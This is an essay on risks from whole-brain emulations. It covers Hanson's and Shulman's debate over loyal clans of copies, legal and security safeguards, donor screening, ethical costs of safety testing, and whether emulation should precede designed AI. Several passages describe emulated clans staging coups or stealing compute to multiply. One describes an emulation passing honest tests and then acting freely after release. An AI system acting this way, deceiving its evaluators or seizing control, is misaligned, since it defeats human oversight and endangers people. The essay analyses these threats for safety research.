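In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson agrees that creatures who share values can coordinate better, but doubts that they gain much from it or that shared values are easy to achieve. Organisms and companies have competed for a long time without producing anything like a world-spanning superorganism. The parts of a single brain share values more than the members of a family or species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy to achieve and useful at every scale, he would expect evolution and history to have produced more of them.

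Hanson thinks Shulman imagines values as a small file that a large mind could easily store in all its parts, but he doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. An emulation who spends years negotiating contracts will change in other ways as she learns, and a copy who spends those years designing bridges will change differently. Finding and correcting the differences in what they want could take a lot of work. Even two people with identical values can coordinate badly, for example if they know different things.

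Restarting everyone from one file would keep their values the same, but Hanson argues that it would greatly reduce innovation. It may be impossible to merge the negotiator's skills and the engineer's into one mind, and a single copy who was fairly good at both might be much worse at each than the specialists. He also argues that because human minds have already evolved to fit into loyal teams, making emulations even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

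Most importantly, Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. Farmers who grew too little food have long faced starvation without belonging to a superorganism. An emulation could agree before copying that her copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. He expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than loyalty to a superorganism would require. Even superorganisms would need property rights to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving their members. Courts that already protected clans from each other could also settle disputes within a clan at little extra cost.

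Hanson therefore sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch", and expects emulated organisations to be at most somewhat larger than today's. In a note added later, he concedes that firms would probably train one worker intensively and copy her for a range of tasks, and that those copies would find it easier to share values and coordinate a bit better.

A reader commented on Overcoming Bias that the kind of values the copies share matters more than the number. Copies who all believe that the individual comes first, or who are all psychopaths, won't become a superorganism by sharing those values, but copies who all put the orders of one command hierarchy above their own lives can be one even if they disagree about everything else. This seems right, and it makes the clan's task easier than Hanson suggests, because the clan would need to preserve obedience but not its members' tastes in music or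 views on marriage.

### Where no court could enforce a contract

The prisoner's dilemma shows why Hanson's reply works well for ordinary business. Anna could make sure that Beth and Clara cooperate by making them care about each other, as Shulman suggests, or by having them sign a contract with a fine of more than 2 points for cheating. With the fine, Beth would get less than 3 points from cheating a cooperative Clara, so she would cooperate even if she were selfish. Copies therefore need much less loyalty when a court can detect cheating and collect the fine.

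Deletion is a harder case, because a copy who agreed to end after an hour may change her mind when the hour is up. Somebody would then have to delete a person who was asking to live. Superorganisms would avoid this problem, which is an advantage over a contract. But a worker can accept deletion without being devoted to her clan. A worker who sees deletion as forgetting an hour may not want to help her copies seize a government. Most of the productivity gains in Shulman's argument require only this acceptance, so they don't show that competition would produce clans united against outsiders.

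His argument is stronger for coups and wars, where no court can make the winners pay a fine. Hanson says little about these beyond admitting that coordination can bring huge gains in war. Hanson's historical evidence is also less persuasive here. Past armies couldn't test one soldier thousands of times and then recruit a million more exactly like her, so their failure to keep everyone loyal is weak evidence about whether a clan could.

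Guards may also need less variety than Hanson's specialists. A firm would suffer if every engineer started each morning with the same ideas, but a government might be happy with guards who did the same job the same way every day. A clan wouldn't need a whole economy to share its values, since a loyal police force and army might be enough to control everyone else.

Identical guards would have their own weaknesses. If an intruder fooled one of them on Monday, he could use the same trick on her replacement on Tuesday. The clan could save a new version who had learned about the trick, but it would have to test her again, and after many updates she might no longer want exactly what the first version wanted.

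Someone other than the clan's donor might benefit. A government or company could select an obedient person, test her copies for loyalty to its own leaders, and use them to guard people outside the clan. The copies would still trust one another, but whoever chose the saved file would decide whose orders they followed.

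## Whether law, choice of donors and secure computers could restrain emulated people

Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely among emulations, much as they already do among strangers who don't love them, including a few who would rob them given the chance. In his view, peace depends less on how kind emulated people are than on whether they live under the same law as everyone else. If he is right, a clan of copies could be loyal to itself and indifferent to the rest of us without being very dangerous.

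### Why short people don't revolt

In 1994, Hanson answered the fear that emulated people would rise up by asking why other groups don't. Short people could try to kill all the tall people, and grown children could refuse to repay their student loans or to keep paying for their parents' state pensions. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely do. Part of his explanation is that short people have tall friends, and that anyone who helps to kill the tall has to worry that blond people will be next, because the killing would have no obvious place to end.

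He thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. So he recommends letting emulations live and work among ordinary people, and lend and sell to them through the same institutions everyone else uses. He thinks it might be a mistake to send emulations into space or under the sea to keep them out of sight, and especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property.

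Hanson later extended the argument to intelligent machines in general. Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for friends, low prices and protection from theft, and wouldn't much care how its residents answered a survey about their values. People living alongside much more capable machines should likewise care mostly that the machines respect property. If the machines needed property law to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law covered human savings, then robbing humans would weaken the law the machines relied on.

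One reply is that humans would gain much more from shared values than from trade. Buying things from the world economy is pleasant, but it would be far better if everyone in that economy wanted above all to please you. Hanson could accept this as a reason to want emulations to be kind as well as law-abiding. A harder objection to answer is that law restrains people only while nobody is strong enough to ignore it. A law that protected humans would also have to stop any one clan from becoming that strong.

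Hanson's forecast makes his advice hard to carry out. In *The Age of Em*, humans live away from the emulations' cities, so the two groups would trade but would rarely be neighbours or colleagues. That looks much like the separation that his 1994 essay associates with war and revolt.

### Owners who couldn't defend themselves

In that forecast, humans would be in roughly the position many people have been in before, owning property but doing no useful work and having little hope of winning a fight.

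Pensioners have mostly kept what they had, though few could defend it by force against younger people. Workers in most rich countries give up part of their wages to support them. But pensioners vote, and many have children who work. Workers also expect to grow old, so they would lose their own pensions if they voted to abolish them. Even with these protections, Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when money ran short.

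Foreign investors have fewer ties to the people who owe them money. Governments usually pay them anyway, partly because they want to borrow again. But Russia's Bolshevik government repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, including those owed to many small French savers.

Conquered peoples have often lost nearly everything, sometimes even when the law was on their side. The Cherokee in Georgia had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee to move west. The settlers' own property law survived, and they continued to buy, sell and inherit the land they had won.

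I think the main weakness in the argument from fear of being next is that everyone could easily tell biological humans from emulations. Height has no natural dividing line, so nobody can be sure where a massacre of the tall would stop. But where everyone can see the line, a society can rob the people on one side of it and keep reliable law on the other. Friendship across the line may not protect them either. Before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, often lived as neighbours and often married each other, but their identity cards recorded which group they belonged to.

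Hanson's retired emulations, though, would be slow, unproductive and dependent on savings, just as humans would be, and every emulated worker who hoped to retire would want a firm rule against robbing the slow. Humans would be safest if their savings were held in the same funds as emulated retirees' savings, on the same legal terms. Emulations could still pass a law that protected only emulated retirees, but they would first have to work out who owned what.

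A handful of cases can't give a probability, but they suggest that defenceless owners keep their property mainly when taking it would also hurt someone who can defend themselves.

### When one side thinks 1,000 times faster

Humans and emulations would find it hard to share institutions if they ran at very different speeds. For an emulated defendant running 1,000 times faster than a human, a two-year lawsuit in a human court would last 2,000 subjective years. Emulations would need their own courts and probably their own legislatures, so the two legal systems might separate even if everyone wanted to keep them together.

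Human property would also come to look very old to fast emulations. An emulated life of 80 subjective years would last 29 days, so a human who collected a monthly dividend would be making about one claim per emulated lifetime, based on a promise made by people long gone. Such promises can last for centuries. In 2015, the British government finished paying off bonds that partly dated back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. But fast emulations would live through those three centuries in less than four months.

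Fast emulations would also leave humans little warning of a crime. Conspirators running a thousand times faster than humans could finish three subjective years of planning a theft in about 26 hours. Human police could hardly react in time, so humans would have to hire fast emulations to watch other fast emulations, and trust the ones they hired. Trucks and soldiers would move no faster than before, which would help protect farms and houses, but not shares and bank balances, which are entries in a computer.

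All of this is much less alarming at a speed-up of five, the 2026 memo's estimate for early emulations. The lawsuit would feel like ten years, which is slow but not unheard of, and the conspirators would need more than seven months. Existing courts and police could probably cope. If the memo is right, people could settle the rules while ordinary law still worked, before anyone became much faster.

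### The case for regulating copies

The bioethicist James Hughes objected that everyone in Hanson's scenario could live under the same law and still be miserable, if the law did nothing about wages or working conditions. He called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson and Hughes (2007) argued about what governments could do instead in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

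Hughes wants governments to move money from rich to poor, guarantee everyone a basic income, and slow the transition if the economy starts doubling every few weeks. He would also limit copying. He says that existing emulations have rights, but possible future ones have no right to be created. He suggests a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a requirement that emulations spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. He accepts that such rules would reduce the incentive to make copies, and compares them to compulsory schooling laws, which made having children less profitable.

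Hanson denied that he opposed regulation. He said economists usually start with a lightly regulated model because it is simple, and then vary it. But he doubted that governments could raise emulated wages very far. In his example, running an emulation costs 1 dollar a year, and the law sets a minimum wage of 100 dollars a year. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, he pays 1,000,000 dollars a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays 10,000 dollars plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies presumably won't complain.

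So John gains up to 990,000 dollars a year by cheating. If inspectors catch one such business in ten, the fine has to exceed 9.9 million dollars to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a minimum wage of 10 dollars, he would gain only 90,000 dollars, and a fine just above 900,000 would be enough. This fits Hanson's guess that regulation could raise wages to perhaps ten times the unregulated level, but not much more. To enforce a higher wage, he thinks, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a haven for cheap copies, which would take global governance. Hughes agreed with him on that last point.

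Hughes replied that people break every law to some extent, and that the answer is better enforcement. He admitted he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeder with police officers would cost too much, but roadside cameras could do it cheaply, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the limit. Cheap surveillance might also catch hidden emulations. He conceded that balancing enforcement and liberty would still be a problem.

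John's scheme also relies on emulations being very cheap, and early ones wouldn't be. By the 2026 memo's figures, each would need about 20,000 specialised chips, so John would need 200 million, far more than he could hide or buy. Regulators could count the first emulations quite easily. If they wanted rules about copying, that would be a good time to make them, since evasion would become easier as hardware got cheaper.

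Part of the disagreement is moral and wouldn't go away with better enforcement. Hanson thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, so he sees a rule that keeps most emulations from existing as a great loss, even if nobody complains. Hughes gives that loss little weight. They also disagreed about who the poor would be. Hanson pointed out that a clan with a billion members who each earn almost nothing could be seen as the poorest people alive or, taken together, as among the richest. Hughes was content to say "rich to poor", but he admitted that counting clans was a serious problem.

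Voting raises the same problem. A clan can win an election by copying itself if every copy has a vote, but if each clan has only one vote, a billion people may have to share it. Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. With 1,000 large clans and eight billion humans, humans would dominate the chamber of personalities, while emulations could dominate the other once there were enough of them. Neither side could then pass a law to rob the other. The veto would protect the weaker side only as long as the stronger side obeyed the constitution, and the stronger side would still need a reason to obey it.

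### Whether owners could keep control of their computers

Property law won't protect anybody if thieves can take over the computers that run emulations. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They worry that change could come too abruptly and that emulation could upset the balance of power between countries. They think the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal.

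Computing time matters because an emulation can't live without it. A clan that takes over a data centre gets room for thousands more of its own members, already trained, whereas a country that conquers a province today gets land and a resentful population. Suppose a clan could steal enough computing time to double its numbers every week. After 20 weeks it would be about a million times larger. A clan that had to buy its computers could grow only as fast as its income allowed, and sellers and neighbours would notice.

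In a comment published with the Hanson-Hughes debate, the novelist David Brin predicted that some emulations would stumble on ways to prey on others and multiply suddenly, whether or not the owners of the computers had forbidden it. Secure computers would have to prevent this kind of evolution by making theft fail, since selection would favour theft only if it worked.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer to develop emulation technology in the open if the computers that run emulations can be made secure. That seems plausible, because many groups would then get emulations at about the same time, and outsiders could check the software for faults. If serious insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, since it would give thieves the same tools as everyone else. They find some arguments that security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods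 and open-source software. Publishing the program that runs emulations need not mean publishing anyone's scan, so a donor could support open-source software and still be horrified at the thought of their scan being released.

I would put a lot of weight on the word "tentatively". Nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a person the way a bank cancels a stolen card. If a clan keeps copies at 1,000 sites, and each site has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of losing one each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 63 per cent. Hanson expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid about this. Some might prefer physical bodies whose skulls destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and might refuse to travel as a file.

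Good security would also make some abuses harder to find. A computer that no outsider can read protects an emulation from thieves, but it could also protect John Smith's hidden workforce, or a torturer. Inspectors would need some way in, which thieves would try to use too. A reasonable compromise might be to let independent inspectors see how many minds a machine was running without being able to copy them, if engineers could build such a system.

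Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. Hanson argued similarly in 1994 that if politics delayed emulation while computers kept improving, the first few emulations could run fast and in huge numbers from the start, and latecomers might never catch up. He feared that this sudden transition would raise the risk of war. Both arguments are much weaker if people use the delay to improve computer security faster than computers get cheaper.

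Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A larger first population could make it harder for any one donor's copies to dominate, provided the emulations came from many different people.

### Choosing donors for character

A project could start with a few carefully chosen donors. Althaus and Baumann recommend screening because the first donors might include malevolent people. How much screening would help depends on how good the test is and who applies.

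Suppose again that one person in a hundred is dangerous, and that a test rejects 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the others. Of every 10,000 applicants, 10 dangerous people and 8,910 others would pass, so about one in 890 of those accepted would be dangerous. If the project needs ten donors, screening lowers the chance of including at least one dangerous person from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the project attracts dangerous people and they make up a tenth of applicants, the chance after screening is about 12 per cent, close to the chance without screening when one applicant in a hundred is dangerous.

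Evidence from years of ordinary life would be harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. Assessors could talk to a candidate's former employees and spouses, and look at how she treated people who could do nothing for her. They might give special credit to someone who once held power and handed it over on time. Developers could also test saved copies before putting an emulation to work, as several writers have proposed. None of these checks would show what a person would do with far more power than she had ever held.

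Some of the first donors may be impossible to interview. Hanson suggested that many early emulations might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of revival, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on them. One obstacle would be gone, since scanning couldn't kill them. But assessors could judge them only from letters, records and friends' memories. People who arrange to be frozen are also an unusual group.

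The choice of donors also depends on who makes it. A company would want productive workers, a government might want obedient soldiers, and a billionaire might choose to copy himself. The lenders in Hanson's 1994 essay would look for capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values". Hughes observed that employers already prefer workers who put in long hours, are perfectly loyal and never organise. A pliable person may be pleasant to live with, but she will also be easier to talk into something terrible. Commercial pressure could therefore produce emulations who rarely cause trouble on their own but are dangerous when controlled by people who want to do harm.

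A public board could license donors, using assessors with no stake in the project. It would have to resist pressure from companies in a hurry, and every country with emulations would need such a board, or the least scrupulous companies would move to a country without one.

Liability law might also make good character profitable. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson mentions holding all the copies of a person responsible for the crimes of any one of them. If the punishment were a fine, each clan of copies could insure against it. Suppose an emulated lawyer costs 5 an hour to run, and her clan's crimes cost its insurer another 0.20 for each hour worked. A more honest clan whose crimes cost its insurer only 0.05 an hour could charge about 3 per cent less. Where wages are barely above running costs, that difference could decide who gets the work, so employers would have a reason to prefer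 honest donors.

Hanson calls this arrangement viable but perhaps not optimal. It would make a copy pay for a crime committed by someone she last resembled 20 years ago. It also covers only crimes that an insurer could afford and a court could punish. That excludes a coup, because nobody would sell insurance against one and the winners wouldn't pay the fine.

With a great many donors, a few bad ones would almost certainly get in, but the others could police them. With only ten, even careful screening could miss one dangerous person, whose copies would then make up a tenth of the emulated population. I would choose many donors and screen them too, because screening is much more reassuring when a single mistake isn't fatal.

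### Whether making an emulation safe would wrong it

People can refuse to be donors, but many other safeguards affect the emulation once it exists. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that such safeguards could seriously wrong the emulation.

In one imagined scenario, a company in 2080 makes an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as a sort of average of their brains and can't think coherently, so engineers adjust her by trial and error for millions of subjective years. Once she can think, they trick her into believing that she has escaped, and watch whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory and change her. They make her feel fear or stress whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having such thoughts. They also test whether she stays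 obedient after a betrayal or a bereavement. Her copies go through about 10 billion subjective years of further testing before the company sells her to the general public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad use Emma to illustrate ten wrongs that developers could easily commit, though they don't claim that most emulations would be treated this way. The company creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and spies on her. It exploits her labour, keeps her confined, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. She might also be harmed in ways that people can't imagine, because her mind has such an odd history.

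Fixing one wrong often makes another worse or defeats the purpose of the safeguard. Keeping backups of every version might avoid destroying anyone, but it would create more people waiting for somebody to decide their fate. Turning off Emma's capacity for pain could damage her in other ways. If the engineers were honest with her about the tests, she could behave well until her release and then do as she liked.

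Bradley and Saad argue that giving Emma a good life overall wouldn't justify mistreating her. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Pleasures given to a later Emma also do nothing for an earlier one whom the company deleted. Every company can excuse itself by saying that a less scrupulous rival would do worse, and companies that do so help to create the race they all fear. Asking for Emma's consent doesn't help much when the engineers have spent years shaping her mind.

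They think these objections hold even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that emulations have interests like ours. Ten billion subjective years is about 125 million lifetimes of 80 years. One per cent of that is still equivalent to 1.25 million people spending their whole lives in Emma's situation.

Unlike the emulations in most of this debate, Emma has no single donor, so nobody knows her character in advance and the company has to give her values by training. The company therefore loses the main advantage of copying a person, a known character, and inflicts most of the harm in trying to replace it. A faithful copy of one willing adult wouldn't need millions of years of confused half-consciousness. The donor could also consent before the scan, when nobody had yet tampered with her mind. She might agree to tests without knowing when they would happen, much as patients agree to a drug trial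 without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo. Her consent wouldn't settle what to do if the copy withdrew it an hour later.

Limiting what emulations can do also seems less objectionable than changing what they want. A law could cap the share of the world's computers that one clan controls, or require people from several clans to approve any dangerous action. Officials and large companies already live with similar restrictions, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. Such limits would be less effective against an emulation bent on harm than rewriting her mind, but they don't require anyone to torment her.

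Bradley and Saad would prefer a worldwide pause until people have a plan for both safety and ethical treatment, though they admit this may be unrealistic. Failing that, they suggest more research, bans on particular designs, legal protection for the systems themselves, and a tax. The tax would rise both with the evidence that a system has morally important interests and with how badly its owner would be treating it if it had them.

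Legal protection for emulations might also make humans safer. Emma is somebody's property, is cut off from society, and has no say in the laws that govern her. Hanson thought these conditions were the most likely to provoke a revolt, and the company created them for the sake of safety. An emulation who could own property and go to court would have something to lose if the law collapsed.

Rights would limit the safeguards in turn. An emulation with a right to privacy could refuse constant monitoring, and one with a right to life could object to deletion. Courts already face this problem with dangerous people, but they could treat a suspected emulation more gently in one way, by pausing her while they examined the evidence. If she were innocent, they could restart her, and she would have spent no time in prison. But if her friends ran at 1,000 times human speed, she would miss 83 years of their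 company during a month's investigation.

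## Whether emulation before designed AI would lower the total danger

None of the safeguards for emulated people would stop somebody from building a designed AI afterwards. Salamon expects emulated researchers to make this happen sooner, because they could work faster than living ones. The total danger of developing emulation first therefore includes the danger from the later AI as well as the danger from the emulated people.

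### Two dangerous transitions

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises the problem that people would face one dangerous transition if designed AI arrived first, but two if emulation did, because they would still have to survive the later arrival of a more capable AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to the chapter, Bostrom thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but finds it unclear whether the total risk across both would be lower. 80,000 Hours warns that the total could be higher if emulation comes first.

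Let *a* be the probability that designed AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives first. If emulation arrives first, let *e* be the probability that emulations cause a catastrophe, and *b* the probability that a later AI causes one if the emulations do not. Developing emulation first is safer only if *e* + (1 − *e*)*b* is less than *a*.

As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.30, *e* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.15. The total risk with emulation first is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 0.235, which is lower than 0.30. If *b* is 0.25, the total is 0.325, which is higher, even though *e* and *b* are each smaller than *a*. The two orders are equally risky when *b* is about 0.22, so emulated people would have to make the later AI about a quarter less dangerous to offset the danger they bring.

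The formula may be slightly biased against emulation first, because it assumes that emulations would be harmless if they arrived after a safe AI. A powerful, well-behaved AI might well keep them in check, but if they still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with AI first would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.335. Emulation first would then be slightly safer even with *b* at 0.25.

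The formula also covers only the chance of catastrophe. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson notes that some people want to delay emulation because they find a world of subsistence wages abominable, while others want to hurry it because they think a vast number of lives worth living would be a great good. Someone who values those lives highly might accept a greater risk to bring them about. Bostrom adds that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want powerful technology soon, since it might save those people from dying within the next century.

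### Would the later AI be less dangerous?

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect *b* to be lower than *a*. Emulated people would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and its arrival should be less explosive. A mind is probably easier to control when its abilities are close to one's own. If some emulated people were cleverer than anyone alive today, they might also be better at working out how to make an AI safe. The group that developed emulation first might get far enough ahead of its rivals to build its AI without rushing.

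However, emulation would also help people who don't care about safety. Two commenters debate this in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. One thinks that safe AI is so much harder to build than unsafe AI that careful researchers could win a race to AI today only with far more people and computers than everyone else. This commenter thinks a small lead might be enough in a race for emulation, and that the winners could then take their time because they would gain little by rushing on to AI. The other replies that the winners might rush anyway, out of "natural stupidity", that emulation would also give careless researchers more time to think, and that careful people are unlikely to control most of the emulations.

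To illustrate the second commenter's point about speed, suppose a team needs 1,000 years of research to build an AI and another 1,000 to make it safe. If every team thinks 1,000 times faster, both happen sooner, but the unsafe AI still comes first. Speed helps only if careful teams get more of it, or if they use their lead to stop the others. Bostrom's point about the smaller gap between emulated people and AI doesn't depend on which teams are faster, so it seems a better reason to expect a lower *b*.

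Bostrom also considers whether the first transition would be slower with emulation. Emulations might use so much hardware that their numbers could grow only gradually, and they might be faster than us without being much cleverer. A slow transition would give people time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he thinks would be bad. The discussion guide questions whether emulation would be slower, and points to an unusual reason to expect sudden progress. Presumably this is because a model that lacks one essential mechanism may be useless, so the last discovery could turn a failed model into a working mind very quickly.

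### What a failed push could cost

People can fund emulation research, but they can't guarantee that emulation will arrive before designed AI. The research may fail, and even a failure can change how dangerous AI is.

Suppose AI will arrive first unless somebody makes a big push for emulation, and the push has a 5 per cent chance of success. If it fails, its discoveries help people build AI sooner and raise the risk from AI to 0.32. Even with the better value of *b*, the total risk is 0.05 × 0.235 + 0.95 × 0.32, or about 0.316, which is higher than the 0.30 without the push.

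With these numbers, the push would need about a 24 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If its chance is 5 per cent, the push would do more harm than good if failure raised the risk from AI by more than about a third of a percentage point. This fits Bostrom's view that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who expect the two technologies to arrive at about the same time. It also makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about controlling AI without emulation, because they have less to lose.

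Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit were very pessimistic. Salamon and Muehlhauser's report of the workshop put humanity's chance of a "win" at roughly 14 per cent if designed AI came first. If anything short of a win counts as a catastrophe, *a* is 0.86. With *e* at 0.10, emulation first would then be better if *b* was below about 0.84.

But the participants still advised against speeding up emulation. They were divided on other considerations, and they thought timing was the most important tiebreaker. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner, and they thought an earlier arrival would lower the chance of a win. They called this their best guess so far and admitted that their way of collecting expert opinion had many shortcomings. A reader asked whether the same argument applied to speeding up designed AI, and Muehlhauser agreed that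 it did.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute leaned slightly the other way. They argued, among other things, that designers could tell an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would recommend after a thousand subjective years of thought. The designers would then not have to write down human values themselves, but they would still need a trustworthy person and an AI that followed the instruction.

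### Partial emulations and brain-inspired AI

A failed push for brain emulation could be harmful because others could use a partial emulation to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying anyone's character. A partial emulation models some of the brain's workings but doesn't amount to a person. It could accurately model a single neuron's behaviour over several days, or a small piece of cortex. Bostrom expected emulation projects to lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced even a distorted human mind.

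In 2026, an opponent of emulation research argued at length that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and that only complete success would help. Some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others, because they lie deep inside it, involve rare cells, or change over days instead of milliseconds. On this view, researchers will therefore understand some of what makes people intelligent long before they can copy a whole person. AI companies are good at turning such discoveries into more capable systems, and nothing forces them to wait until researchers also understand the parts of the brain that make people kind.

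The objection applies even if a project starts with flies and mice, as supporters of emulation say a sensible one would. They argue that an emulated mouse isn't going to take over the world, but other people could take the model of its cortex, build a much larger version and train it to do useful work. If the model included the way a mouse learns, the result might be far more capable than any mouse.

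Secrecy might prevent this, but the project would probably take many people many years, and some of those people would leave for other jobs. Researchers could also try to copy a brain without learning how any part of it works. They would still have to invent tools for copying, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of one. Another suggestion is to emulate only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes involved in learning. The emulation might then resemble the donor for half a minute, but it couldn't form lasting memories or new ideas. The opponent doubts it would be much more useful than a language model.

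A better objection is that AI companies are already making rapid progress without help from brain research, so a few more ideas from neuroscience might make little difference. The opponent replies that emulations could protect people from AI only by doing something that the AI systems of the time could not. The project would get that ability working on a computer before it had copied a complete person, and others could then take it.

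This seems right if the plan is for emulated people to outthink everyone else's AI. It is less convincing if people want emulations mainly for their motives. A trustworthy emulation could help supervise AI systems even if it had no ability they lacked, although it would be very expensive at the 2026 memo's prices.

There is little evidence about how large the spillover would be. The opponent accepts that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress on the relevant questions. The people at the Future of Humanity Institute who knew the most about neurobiology tended to expect the most difficulty in getting AI from a partial emulation. One commenter on the 2011 workshop argued similarly that understanding neurons would leave us about as far from building a mind as understanding transistors does. Another replied that evolution has already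 arranged neurons into working minds, which engineers could study and imitate.

Investors apparently think brain research could be useful for AI. A company called Flourish has reportedly raised 500 million dollars, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If Flourish succeeds, an emulation project would reveal less that AI developers didn't already know. The argument against the project would then be weaker, but the danger from AI would also be greater.

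### Byrnes's case for mapping the wiring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, largely agrees that projects aimed at whole human emulations would do more harm than good. But in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argued for faster progress in connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to one another.

Byrnes thinks that much of the brain, including the cortex, runs large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small, specialized circuits, which he thinks produce innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts behind compassion. Someone who understood only the learning algorithms might be able to build a very capable AI but wouldn't know how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out these specialized circuits first, preferably long before they understand the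 cortex. He complains that nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning parts.

A wiring map would help researchers understand the deep circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem more than it would help them understand the cortex. Most of the cortex's wiring records what a particular brain has learned and gives only indirect evidence about how it learned. In the deep circuits, the wiring is a large part of what researchers need to know, though they would still need experiments to find out what each circuit does.

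Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, similarly complain that the largest detailed maps of mammalian brains cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex and leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They hope that maps of those structures would give designers ideas about what to reward an AI for. Companies now train language models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which shape a model's behaviour but may do little to change its internal drives.

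The opponent of emulation research is slightly sympathetic to wiring maps, but worries that publishing one would make partial emulations easier. Byrnes answers that small laboratories have already measured most of what a big map could reveal about how a typical patch of cortex works. He acknowledges some risk of helping AI builders, but thinks the likely benefit to safety justifies the risk.

The two also disagree about what delay can achieve. The opponent hopes that treaties and social pressure could hold back AI for a long time, which would make any leak damaging. Byrnes thinks somebody will build it eventually, and that safety researchers should start slow projects now, such as a map of the human brain that may not be ready until 2040 or 2050. His argument doesn't depend on emulation coming first, or even working, since the map could help people design a safer AI.

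Byrnes would like emulation to come first, but doesn't expect it. He disagrees with Hanson's idea that people could copy a brain without understanding it. Byrnes says that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed by simulating every transistor in its circuits. Engineers can run old games easily only because they understand what the circuits are doing. If brains are similar, researchers will have to understand how the brain learns before they can emulate one, and somebody could use that understanding to build brain-inspired AI first.

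A complete wiring map made in advance could make this race nearly a tie. Even then, Byrnes gives reasons why emulation might take years longer. Engineers building an AI could replace any part they didn't understand with something artificial, while an emulation would need the original. Engineers building an emulation might also find that a donor's memories don't transfer easily into a form that suits computer chips, or that they need chemical measurements the map doesn't contain.

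### How far emulation has got

Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram and accurate models of neural activity, the effects of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and how experience changes the wiring. No existing model has all of these. Researchers have made basic models that include every neuron of a roundworm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, but they have modelled only parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

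Research on fruit flies shows what scientists can do with a good map of a brain. Over five years, scientists traced the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used the map to build a model, sent artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, and found that activity spread through it much as it does in real flies. The model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. But the group silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

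The roundworm has only about 300 neurons, yet it remains difficult to emulate because scientists can't record enough of what those neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that is free to crawl. A crawling worm bends and swings its head so much that software loses track of individual cells. Wiring maps don't solve this problem, since they come from dead tissue and don't show how strongly or how often a living neuron fires.

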